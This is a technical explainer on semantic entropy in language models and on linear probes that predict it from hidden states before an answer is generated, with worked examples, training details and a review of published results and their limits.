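# Hidden-state probes that predict semantic entropy before a language model answers

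## What is semantic entropy, and what does it mean to probe for it?

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. It is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread over more meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* to estimate when to trust a model's free-form answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and used it to detect what they call confabulations, which are fluent answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect).

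Measuring semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because the model must generate five to ten answers to assess one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a single vector inside the model whether semantic entropy is high or low. One version reads that vector before the model starts to answer. It works fairly well, but its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it detects something like doubt inside the model or has only learned which questions produce answers that vary in meaning.

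### Hidden states and sampled answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers, and one run of the network over the text so far is a forward pass. The network first turns each token into a vector, usually thousands of numbers long, and each layer then adds something to it. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the vector for token *i* after layer *l* is

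$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

The term *a* comes from attention, which gathers information from this position and earlier ones, and *f* comes from a feed-forward step, which then transforms the information at this position. The vector *h* is the hidden state at that layer and position. A question of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 640 hidden states, not counting the starting vectors. Because attention can draw on all earlier positions, the hidden state at the last prompt token can hold information about the entire question before the model generates any of the answer.

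From the hidden state at the last position and the top layer *L*, the model computes its next-token distribution. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula compactly:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

LN is a rescaling step. The matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> produces a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities describe only the next token, not the meaning of the whole answer, which the model has yet to write.

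To get an answer, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the model produces an end marker. A setting called temperature divides all the scores before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the draws more varied. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperatures near zero, the model gives practically the same answer every time.

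Semantic entropy therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model. Farquhar and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, restricting the draws to the fifty most probable tokens and, within those, to the ones that make up 90% of the probability. They took one more answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt. Kuhn and colleagues had found that semantic entropy predicted correctness best at temperature 0.5, because samples at lower temperatures were too alike and those at higher temperatures were less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues found that their method was not very sensitive to such choices for detecting errors. But semantic entropy is harder to interpret as a measure of the model's confidence, because changing the temperature can change it even when the network and the question stay the same.

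### Why entropy over wordings misleads

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and log *K* when *K* outcomes are equally likely.

Entropy computed over a model's possible output strings treats different wordings of the same answer as separate outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although Paris now has nine tenths of the probability. Counting the two Paris strings as one outcome lowers the entropy to 0.33.

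Longer answers also tend to add more to the entropy, because the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the string gets longer. Researchers often compensate by averaging over length, which has some empirical success but, as Farquhar and colleagues concede, little theoretical justification.

### The computation

The method has three steps: sample several answers, sort them into clusters that share a meaning, and take the entropy of the cluster probabilities.

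Two answers belong to the same semantic cluster if each entails, or implies, the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" is equivalent to the full sentence only as a reply to the question about France. A second language model classifies each pair. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a fairly small model fine-tuned for entailment, and checked it against 300 hand-labelled cases. It was right on 92.7% of those from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of those from CoQA, where the answer lies in a supplied passage. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches.

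Two-way entailment can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate clusters and the model was rated as uncertain even though its answers were consistent.

Formally, let *x* be the question, *s* a possible answer made of tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub>, and *C* a cluster. Then

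$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_{<i}, x), \qquad p(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x)$$

$$H(x) = -\sum_{C} p(C \mid x)\,\log p(C \mid x)$$

Nobody can evaluate these sums exactly, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Farquhar and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and rescale the totals to sum to one. (The 2023 paper had averaged −log *p* over the clusters with equal weight, which gives rare meanings as much influence as common ones.) They also offer a discrete version, which needs no access to token probabilities. If *n*<sub>k</sub> of the *N* samples land in cluster *k*, then

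$$p(C_k \mid x) \approx \frac{n_k}{N}$$

The two versions performed about equally well in their tests, and Kossen and colleagues use the discrete one to label the training data for their probes.

Take ten answers to a question about the capital of Australia, of which six mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

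That is about the entropy of two and a half equally likely answers. Ten samples can give at most ln 10, about 2.30 nats, when all ten disagree. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) uses bits and five samples, so its maximum is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. A small model that picked options D, A, B, D and C on a multiple-choice item scored 1.92 bits.

If six of the ten answers had meant Sydney and three Canberra, the result would still be 0.90. Semantic entropy does not depend on which answer is most common or whether that answer is true. In Mudgal's tests, a small model, Gemma 3 1B, gave consistent but incorrect answers, and its semantic entropy stayed near zero across all the datasets.

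This ceiling can make the estimate too low. If a model would spread its answers evenly over twenty meanings, the true entropy is ln 20, about 3.00 nats, which no set of ten samples can reach. More generally, small samples miss rare meanings, so the discrete estimate tends to be too low. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no unbiased entropy estimator exists in general, though corrections help. One standard correction estimates the probability of unseen meanings as the share of samples whose meaning appeared only once. In the Canberra example that share is one in ten, and the correction raises the estimate from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared ten-sample estimates with a reference value from a hundred samples for five models. The mean squared error was between 0.09 and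 0.68 on HotpotQA, a general-knowledge set with supporting text, but between 1.64 and 2.04 on biomedical questions from BioASQ. A probe trained on ten-sample labels therefore learns from values that are too low on average, with an error that varies by type of question.

### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a network's hidden states while leaving the network itself unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used such probes to measure how easily a straight boundary separates classes at each layer. For a yes-or-no property the usual choice is logistic regression:

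$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that best reproduce the known labels. In a semantic entropy probe, the label is whether the question's semantic entropy was high or low.

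The standard score for such a classifier is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. For example, if two wrong answers have semantic entropies of 0.9 and 1.4, and two right answers have 0.3 and 1.0, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.75. AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, so a probe could have an excellent AUROC and still output probabilities that are far too high or too low.

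Research on semantic entropy uses AUROC to score two tasks. The first is predicting whether an answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC on this task of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over wordings, across 30 combinations of model and dataset, which is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning matters. The second task is predicting from a hidden state whether semantic entropy is high. A probe could do this perfectly and still miss every error that the model repeats consistently, because semantic entropy is low when the sampled answers share a meaning.

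A successful probe also provides only limited evidence about how the model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a property that is encoded in a hidden state from one that is merely computable from it, and points out that later layers may never use what a probe decodes. Linear probes are less likely to compute the property themselves, because they have little capacity, but they don't show whether the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work had largely assumed that models use the information probes find.

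### Uncertainty or forecast

Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would not be measuring a credence, which is an agent's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that a proposition is true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is the capital of Australia thinks it somewhat more likely than not. In the worked example, the closest thing to a credence is the 0.6 share of answers that mean Canberra. The entropy of 0.90 is not a degree of confidence in any proposition. High entropy also need not reflect ignorance, since a model asked to name any river in France may give ten different correct answers. Statisticians distinguish uncertainty that comes from missing information (epistemic) from variability in the data themselves (aleatoric). *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as aleatoric, while Farquhar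 and colleagues do not draw the distinction in their analysis.

Kossen and colleagues regard semantic entropy as an inherent property of the model that its hidden states should encode. They suggest that the probe may detect a state such as uncertainty after the model fails to gather the relevant facts. On this view, the model is already uncertain about what its answer will mean when it reaches the end of the question, and this uncertainty causes the later samples to vary in meaning.

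On the forecast reading, the probe only learns to predict the sampling spread. It is trained on measurements of spread, so it can use any feature of the hidden state that accompanies spread in the training questions, such as an obscure name, a topic or the form of answer the question calls for. Similarly, an insurer can predict accidents from a driver's age and postcode without detecting how the driver feels on the road. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found a related problem when they tested probes meant to detect truth. The probes failed on negated statements, and they concluded that the probes had probably learned to track something that merely correlates with truth. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that a successful probe still shows that the hidden state carries correlational information about the probe's target. That is a fair point, and it is consistent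 with the forecast reading.

The network might also represent a forecast of its own answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that for a model's answer frequencies to match its accuracy, the model must implicitly have information, before it answers, about how its probability is divided among the possible answers. It doesn't need information about which answer is correct. A probe could then be reading this forecast, which would still concern the network's future output rather than a fact such as the capital of Australia.

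Both readings predict a high AUROC on questions like those in the training set, so that result cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when the kind of question stays fixed while the model's knowledge varies, and when an experimenter alters the hidden state directly. If the probed state is the model's uncertainty, changing it should change how the model answers, such as how widely its samples vary or how readily it declines to reply. If the probe has only found a correlate of the spread, changing the state may have no effect on the later layers.

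## How is a probe trained to predict semantic entropy before the answer, and how well does it do?

A semantic entropy probe is trained on pairs, each consisting of a hidden state from one run of the model on a question and the semantic entropy of the model's answers to that question. Kossen and colleagues collected 2,000 pairs for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length ones. Collecting the pairs takes a lot of compute because each one requires ten extra answers, but it is done only once. The trained probe needs one hidden state and a few thousand multiplications per question.

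### From a question to a training example

For each question, the model first writes one answer greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and the software stores the hidden states from this run. The model then answers ten more times at temperature 1, with the same restrictions on unlikely tokens that Farquhar and colleagues used. The software calculates the discrete semantic entropy from these ten answers, excluding the greedy one.

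Researchers could train a semantic entropy probe on any suitable collection of questions, because this procedure doesn't use the correct answers, whereas training an accuracy probe requires labeling each answer as right or wrong.

The probe does not predict the entropy itself. Kossen and colleagues reduce each value to a label, high or low, and choose the threshold γ that makes the values within each group as similar as possible:

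$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{j:\,H(x_j)<\gamma}\left(H(x_j)-\bar H_{\text{low}}\right)^2+\sum_{j:\,H(x_j)\geq\gamma}\left(H(x_j)-\bar H_{\text{high}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *H*(*x*<sub>j</sub>) is the semantic entropy for question *j*, and the barred terms are the averages of the two groups. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.0 nats. A threshold between 0.9 and 1.6 gives a total squared error of 0.62, one between 0.3 and 0.9 gives 0.68, and all others give much larger errors. The rule therefore puts the question with entropy 0.9 in the low group, while a median split would put it in the high group.

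Kossen and colleagues used binary labels because they ultimately wanted to predict whether an answer was correct, yes or no, and because they wanted a fair comparison with accuracy probes, whose labels are already binary. They also tried splitting the questions into equal halves, which worked slightly less well. Soft labels, which vary smoothly between 0 and 1 around the threshold, did not improve results in early tests.

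The last step is to fit a logistic regression to the hidden states and labels, with a standard penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because the probe has more weights than training examples. In Llama-2-7B, one of the models tested, a hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe of that size can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its performance on new questions is evidence that the hidden states contain information about semantic entropy.

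An output of 0.8 from the fitted probe means an estimated 80% chance that the question's semantic entropy is above the threshold. The output is not an entropy value or the probability that the answer is wrong. The threshold depends on the model and the questions in the training set.

### Before and after the answer

Kossen and colleagues trained separate probes on hidden states at two positions. The last answer token comes at the end of the greedy answer, so its hidden state can contain information about the answer's content. The last prompt token comes before the model writes anything, so a probe there needs only one forward pass over the prompt. Their prompts end with the cue "Answer:", so the last prompt token is the same for every question, and its hidden states differ only because attention brings in information from the earlier text.

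The experiments used five models. Four gave short answers: Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini (3.8B), where B stands for billions of parameters. Llama-2-70B also gave long answers, as did Llama-3-70B. The questions came from TriviaQA, BioASQ, SQuAD (questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages) and NQ Open (questions that people typed into Google). The short-answer prompt contained five examples and an instruction to reply as briefly as possible, and the answers averaged about 15 characters. The long-answer prompt called for a single complete sentence, and the answers averaged about 100 characters.

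For short answers, probes at the last answer token distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. Kossen and colleagues describe the results at the last prompt token as slightly lower but consistently good, without giving a range. Access to the finished answer therefore added little. Some of the highest values deserve less weight. Llama-2-7B did very well on BioASQ even in early layers, probably because many BioASQ questions are yes-no questions, whose answers can't vary much in meaning.

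For short answers, the AUROC generally rose towards the later layers. When Kossen and colleagues combined five neighbouring layers for their summary comparisons, semantic entropy probes did best with the last five of 32 layers in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and the last five of 80 in Llama-2-70B. Accuracy probes did best at earlier layers in the two smaller models, at layers 18 to 22 in Llama-2-7B and 12 to 16 in Mistral-7B.

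For long answers, the AUROC more often peaked in intermediate layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the final layers mostly compute the next token, which in a full sentence usually depends more on grammar than on the answer's content. This explanation makes sense for the last prompt token, since a short answer starts with its content while a sentence may start with "The". It works less well for the last answer token, where the next token is the end marker in both cases. The difference between short and long answers is also only a tendency, since the layers they selected for long answers were still near the top (74 to 78 in Llama-2-70B and 76 to 80 in Llama-3-70B).

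With hidden states from the last answer token, semantic entropy probes separated high from low entropy better than accuracy probes separated right from wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues take this as support for their view that semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it.

The two kinds of label also differ in quality. A semantic entropy label summarises ten answers, and the threshold splits the scores into the two groups whose averages are furthest apart relative to their spread. A correctness label depends on a single answer and on a reference answer that may be wrong. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model correctly defined nuclear fission, but the marking system counted the answer as a hallucination because the reference answers were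 all variants of "Split", including an album of that name. Labelling errors like this lower an accuracy probe's AUROC regardless of what the hidden states contain.

### What the labels leave out

Questions on the same side of the threshold all get the same binary label. In the example with six questions, a question that the model always answers the same way and one whose answers spread over three meanings would both be labelled "low". A probe could therefore reach a high AUROC without tracking finer differences in entropy. Losing this detail may matter little in practice, at least for detecting errors. Ji and colleagues found that probes trained on the numerical values and probes trained on binary labels performed similarly.

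When training long-answer probes for Llama-2-70B, Kossen and colleagues removed questions whose semantic entropy fell between the 55th and 80th percentiles, a quarter of the data, to give the probe a clearer contrast between high and low entropy. This improved performance slightly, but they found it unnecessary for Llama-3-70B.

The labels are also noisy, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of the entropy. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and a different one 10% of the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, but there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all ten samples agree, which makes the measured entropy zero. Such errors change the label mainly when the true entropy is near the threshold. With a 70/30 split, the true entropy is 0.61 nats, and a threshold of 0.6 would give the wrong label in about 38% of ten-sample measurements.

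Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, measured how much the number of samples matters. For three models and four question sets, they generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions, then estimated semantic entropy from only a few of them. With the discrete estimate, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.68 over the twelve combinations with two samples per question and 0.76 with five. Estimates from ten samples are less noisy than those from five, but McCabe and colleagues still found considerable error at ten in their hundred-sample comparisons.

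Their Bayesian estimator starts with a prior distribution over the ways a model might divide its probability among meanings, updates it with the counts from the samples, and averages the entropy over the updated distribution. It also uses the probability of each sampled string. If a model gives the string "Paris" a probability of 0.4, then the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.4, even if only one sample contained it. With two samples per question, this estimator averaged an AUROC of 0.75, almost matching the discrete estimate with five. When Ciosek and colleagues also varied the number of samples, so that harder questions got more, they needed only 59% as many samples as the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. They note that their approach is compatible with probes, which could be trained on these better estimates.

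Longer answers add a different kind of noise because they include details the question did not ask for. Ji and colleagues asked a model which horse won the 2013 Grand National. The sampled answers they print all name the right horse, Auroras Encore, but differ on the jockey and the finishing time, and the measured semantic entropy was 1.83 nats. A probe trained on this label would learn to treat the model as uncertain about the question, although the model named the same winner each time.

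The test labels also come from ten samples, and their random noise makes a probe look worse than it is. Even a probe that predicted the true entropy perfectly would get an AUROC below 1. Systematic errors in the labels can instead inflate the score. If some type of question regularly gets labels that are too high, a probe can learn to recognise that type and reproduce the error.

### Newer models: the probe against sampling

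Later researchers have tested the same method on newer models than those in the 2024 study, mostly measuring how well the probe detects wrong answers. The natural benchmark is semantic entropy computed from actual samples, which the probe is meant to replace.

Ji and colleagues made this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe at the last prompt token and sentence-length answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) made it for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. They also read the hidden state at the last prompt token, but they split semantic entropy at the median. They chose the layer by cross-validation on the training questions, to avoid picking one that happens to suit the test questions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

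| Model | Questions | Probe before the answer | Sampled semantic entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.792 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open | 0.541 | 0.653 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.01 |
| Average of four models | TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.826 | 0.08 |
| Average of four models | BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.760 | 0.04 |
| Average of four models | MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.702 | 0.09 |

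The probe does worse than sampling in every row, and on NQ-Open it is barely better than guessing. Kossen and colleagues also found that their probes did worse than sampling, so a gap is unsurprising, but a loss of around 0.1 is large for a method meant to save computation without losing much accuracy.

The difference on PopQA may be small because of how refusals were counted. Ji and colleagues did not count a refusal to answer as a hallucination, whereas the original study counted it as an error. Llama-3.1-8B refused 43% of the PopQA questions, compared with 5% on TriviaQA and 9% on NQ-Open. A score can therefore do well on PopQA partly by separating refusals from answers, rather than right answers from wrong ones.

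The averages for the four models also don't show how much the gap between the probe and sampling varies by model and dataset. On TriviaQA, the probe for Gemma 3 4B nearly matched sampling (AUROC 0.748 against 0.752), while the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was far behind (0.723 against 0.884). For Ministral 8B, the probe came close on BioASQ (0.798 against 0.811) but was near chance on MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions (0.539 against 0.772). Each test used about 150 questions, so the individual AUROCs have a standard error of roughly 0.04. The large gaps for Llama on TriviaQA and Ministral on MedicalQA are unlikely to be due to chance.

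These results measure how well the probes detect errors, which is only indirect evidence of how well they predict semantic entropy. A probe may detect errors poorly because it predicts entropy poorly, or because that model's entropy is a weak sign of error. Comparing the probe with sampling helps to separate these explanations. Where sampling works well and the probe does not, as with Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, the probe must be missing information that the samples contain. But a probe could also detect errors better than sampled entropy does, because a hidden state might contain information about correctness that the samples lack.

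Accuracy probes are the other obvious alternative, since they take just as little compute to run. In the 2024 tests, the two kinds of probe were about equally good at detecting errors when the test questions came from the same set as the training questions. Phillips and colleagues found that accuracy probes did better on TriviaQA (0.801 against 0.745 on average) and MedicalQA (0.659 against 0.610), with almost no difference on BioASQ. Someone with marked answers to similar questions would therefore probably do better with an accuracy probe. The original case for semantic entropy probes was that they need no marked answers and transferred better to question sets outside the training data.

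One reason for the gap is that models can be consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, a large share of Qwen3 4B's answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, including many wrong ones. The model's accuracy probe still gave many of those wrong answers a higher risk score. Its AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for sampled semantic entropy and 0.779 for the semantic entropy probe.

Phillips and colleagues also tested using these scores to decide whether a system should answer. They set a target error rate between 5% and 30%, chose the score threshold that met it on one set of questions, and measured the actual error rate on another. On TriviaQA, the probe and sampled semantic entropy both missed the target by about 8 percentage points on average. On BioASQ, the probe missed by 19 points and sampling by 11. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, neither method could bring the error rate down to 15% unless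 the system declined nearly every question. A score with an AUROC of about 0.8 can therefore still perform poorly on the answers that look safest, which matter most in a medical setting.

All these newer tests involve small models. The 2024 study tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, but Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B are far behind the strongest models of 2026. Probing requires access to hidden states, so outside researchers cannot try it on models whose developers keep the weights private. There is therefore little public evidence on how well the method works on the strongest models.

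### Code, web search and reasoning steps

Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, applied the method to programming. Programs that look different can do the same thing, so they clustered programs by behaviour using symbolic execution, which analyses what a program does across many possible inputs. Their main probe, a small neural network that read the language model's last three layers, was more powerful than a linear probe. On problems from the HumanEval benchmark, its AUROC for predicting high semantic entropy from the last prompt token was 0.89 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.67 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.62 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

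After the program was complete, the corresponding values were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.88. Probing before the answer therefore worked much better for one model and clearly worse for the other two, whereas Kossen and colleagues reported a small and consistent drop. HumanEval has only 164 problems, most of which went into training and tuning, so these numbers are imprecise. They still suggest that, before a model has written any code, a probe can predict to some extent how much its programs will vary.

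That prediction was hard to use. Rakasi and colleagues had each model switch to a more elaborate decoding method whenever the probe predicted high entropy at the start. On 31 test problems, Llama solved one more than before, Qwen one fewer and DeepSeek two fewer. On 155 harder problems from BigCodeBench, Llama solved four fewer, Qwen seven fewer and DeepSeek one more. This is partly because the probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with whether the programs worked (between −0.20 and −0.48). The decoding method may also be a reason, since changing how a model writes a program does not necessarily improve the program.

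In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model questions from HotpotQA and let it search the web for evidence. They ran each question 20 times, clustered the final answers, and trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict whether the semantic entropy was high. Both kinds of probe worked, and did better on later layers. HotpotQA's difficulty ratings were a poor guide to semantic entropy, because easy, medium and hard questions produced similar numbers of clusters. The probes must therefore have used something more specific than the rated difficulty.

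However, Shi and colleagues took the hidden state after the model had read the search results, so their experiment does not show that the state contains this information when the model first receives the question. The experiment also does not separate the reasons the final answers differ, such as the model being unsure how to interpret the evidence or different searches returning different evidence.

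In *Beyond Tokens*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict the probability of one particular meaning, such as the 0.6 for Canberra in the earlier example, rather than semantic entropy. They apply this to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large model checks it, so that the large model has less to write. Standard versions compare individual tokens and often reject a draft that has the right meaning but different wording. Dong and colleagues instead compare the probability of the draft's meaning under each model.

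To train the predictor, they had each model continue partial solutions to mathematics and science problems 20 times, clustered the continuations by meaning, and labelled each continuation with the share of samples in its cluster. This gave them about 400,000 examples, far more than Kossen and colleagues had. They then fitted a three-layer neural network to the shares without applying a threshold. Their large models were DeepSeek-R1-32B and QwQ-32B, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The predictor uses hidden states averaged over a step that the small model has already drafted, so it too makes its prediction after the text exists.

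The system ran 2.7 times as fast as DeepSeek-R1-32B alone and 2.1 times as fast as QwQ-32B alone, with average accuracy losses of 4.9% and 3.9%. When random numbers replaced the predictions, accuracy with DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 57.3% to 30.8% on GPQA-D, a set of difficult science questions, and from 89.2% to 77.5% on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems. Using only the last layer instead of all layers also reduced accuracy, most clearly on the harder competition problems of AIME24, where it fell from 55.3% to 40.0%.

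Dong and colleagues also tested how much the method depends on correct clustering by moving some answers into the wrong clusters. Accuracy on AMC23 fell from 89.2% to 86.6% with 10% of the answers misplaced. With 30% misplaced, it fell to 71.7%, which is worse than using random numbers.

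## Does the probe read the model's uncertainty or the kind of question it was asked?

For a given model, the prompt fixes the hidden state at the last prompt token. With the decoding settings and clustering rule held constant, it also fixes the true semantic entropy, because the prompt and the model's weights determine the probability of every possible answer. Only the measured entropy varies between sets of samples. A probe at this position therefore always predicts one property of the question from others. The issue is whether it relies on something this particular model has computed about its own knowledge or on cues that any reader of the question could use.

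Someone who has never seen the model can guess that "Is insulin a protein?" will produce fewer different answers than "Who directed this film?", and that the answers will vary less for a famous film than for an obscure one. But that person could not tell which of two equally obscure films the model has learned about. A probe needs information from inside the model to predict that.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, write the distinction as

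$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}$$

The public part of the hidden state *h* contains features that any model can extract from the question, such as its topic and the people it names. The private part contains information specific to one model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact the question asks for. A probe can use either part or both, and its AUROC does not show which it uses.

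The hidden state contains detailed information about the question itself. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained linear probes at the last prompt token to sort requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need a calculation or similar processing, and whether they change anything in the world. The probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests, depending on the model. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, found that a linear probe at the same position can predict how difficult human annotators rated a mathematics problem. A semantic entropy probe could therefore use this kind of information, whether or not the hidden state also contains anything like doubt.

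### Yes-no questions

A semantic entropy probe can succeed by recognising the kind of question. The clearest sign of this is the Llama-2-7B probe's high AUROC on BioASQ, even in early layers, where the model has had little chance to retrieve a fact. Kossen and colleagues attribute the high score to the many yes-no questions in the dataset. If a model answers only yes or no, its semantic entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas ten answers to an open question can reach 2.30 if they all differ in meaning. Llama-2-7B was right on only 43% of BioASQ questions, so presumably its answers to the open ones varied a lot and the question format alone was a good guide to whether entropy was high.

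A small example shows how far this can go. Take 100 questions, of which 40 are yes-no questions and 60 are open, and put the threshold for high entropy at 1 nat. All 40 yes-no questions are then low. Suppose that 40 of the open questions are high and 20 are low. A probe that recognises only the format gives every open question the same high score and every yes-no question the same low score. When it compares a high-entropy question with a low-entropy one, it is right if the low one is a yes-no question (two thirds of the time) and has to guess if the low one is open:

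$$\tfrac{40}{60}\times 1 + \tfrac{20}{60}\times 0.5 \approx 0.83$$

This probe has a pooled AUROC of 0.83 even though it has no information about which open questions are difficult for the model. A better probe that also ranks the open questions with an AUROC of 0.70 would have a pooled AUROC of 0.90. The two pooled figures look similar, but only the better probe could be reading the model's uncertainty.

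The remedy is to compute the AUROC separately for each type of question. Kossen and colleagues do not report a figure for BioASQ without its yes-no questions, but Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) make a related comparison in *Confidence Without Cause*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B physics problems containing an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They then trained a probe at the last prompt token to predict whether changing the detail would lower the model's confidence in the right answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.82 on 15 new groups of problems. Within a single type of irrelevant detail it was 0.67 to 0.69, so part of the pooled score came from telling the types apart.

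The question format may also explain why Phillips and colleagues' probe for Ministral 8B detected errors well on BioASQ but not on open-ended medical questions. A model that guesses on a yes-no question is right about half the time, so recognising the format helps a probe predict errors as well as entropy.

TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ Open contain few yes-no questions, so such questions cannot explain the results on those datasets. The probe could still be responding to milder differences between kinds of question. A question that asks for a date has more plausible answers than one that asks for a continent, and some questions have several correct answers. A text classifier could learn to recognise many of these differences.

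### Adding a passage that contains the answer

Kossen and colleagues tested in one experiment whether their probes respond to semantic entropy or to something correlated with it. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage that makes the answer easy to extract. They normally leave this passage out, but for this test they put it before the question and applied a probe trained only on questions without passages. Llama-2-7B's mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell.

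This is better evidence than a high AUROC because the question stays the same while the information available to the model changes. A probe that detected only the question's topic or form should have given the same score both times.

The probe could still be responding to the passage itself rather than to the model's lower uncertainty. It had not seen passages in training, so it cannot have learned to associate them with low entropy. But a linear probe scores any hidden state, even one unlike its training data, and a long passage may shift all the hidden states in the same direction. If that shift happened to lower the scores, the probe would appear to have detected the drop in entropy. An unrelated passage of the same length would test this, because both the entropy and the score should then stay high. Kossen and colleagues report no such control. They also don't report whether the probe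 could still rank the questions with passages by entropy, which would be harder to explain by a uniform shift.

The experiment's probes also read the hidden state at the last answer token. By then the model has written an answer, often one it could copy from the passage, and the hidden state may reflect the copying. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether a probe at the last prompt token would respond the same way.

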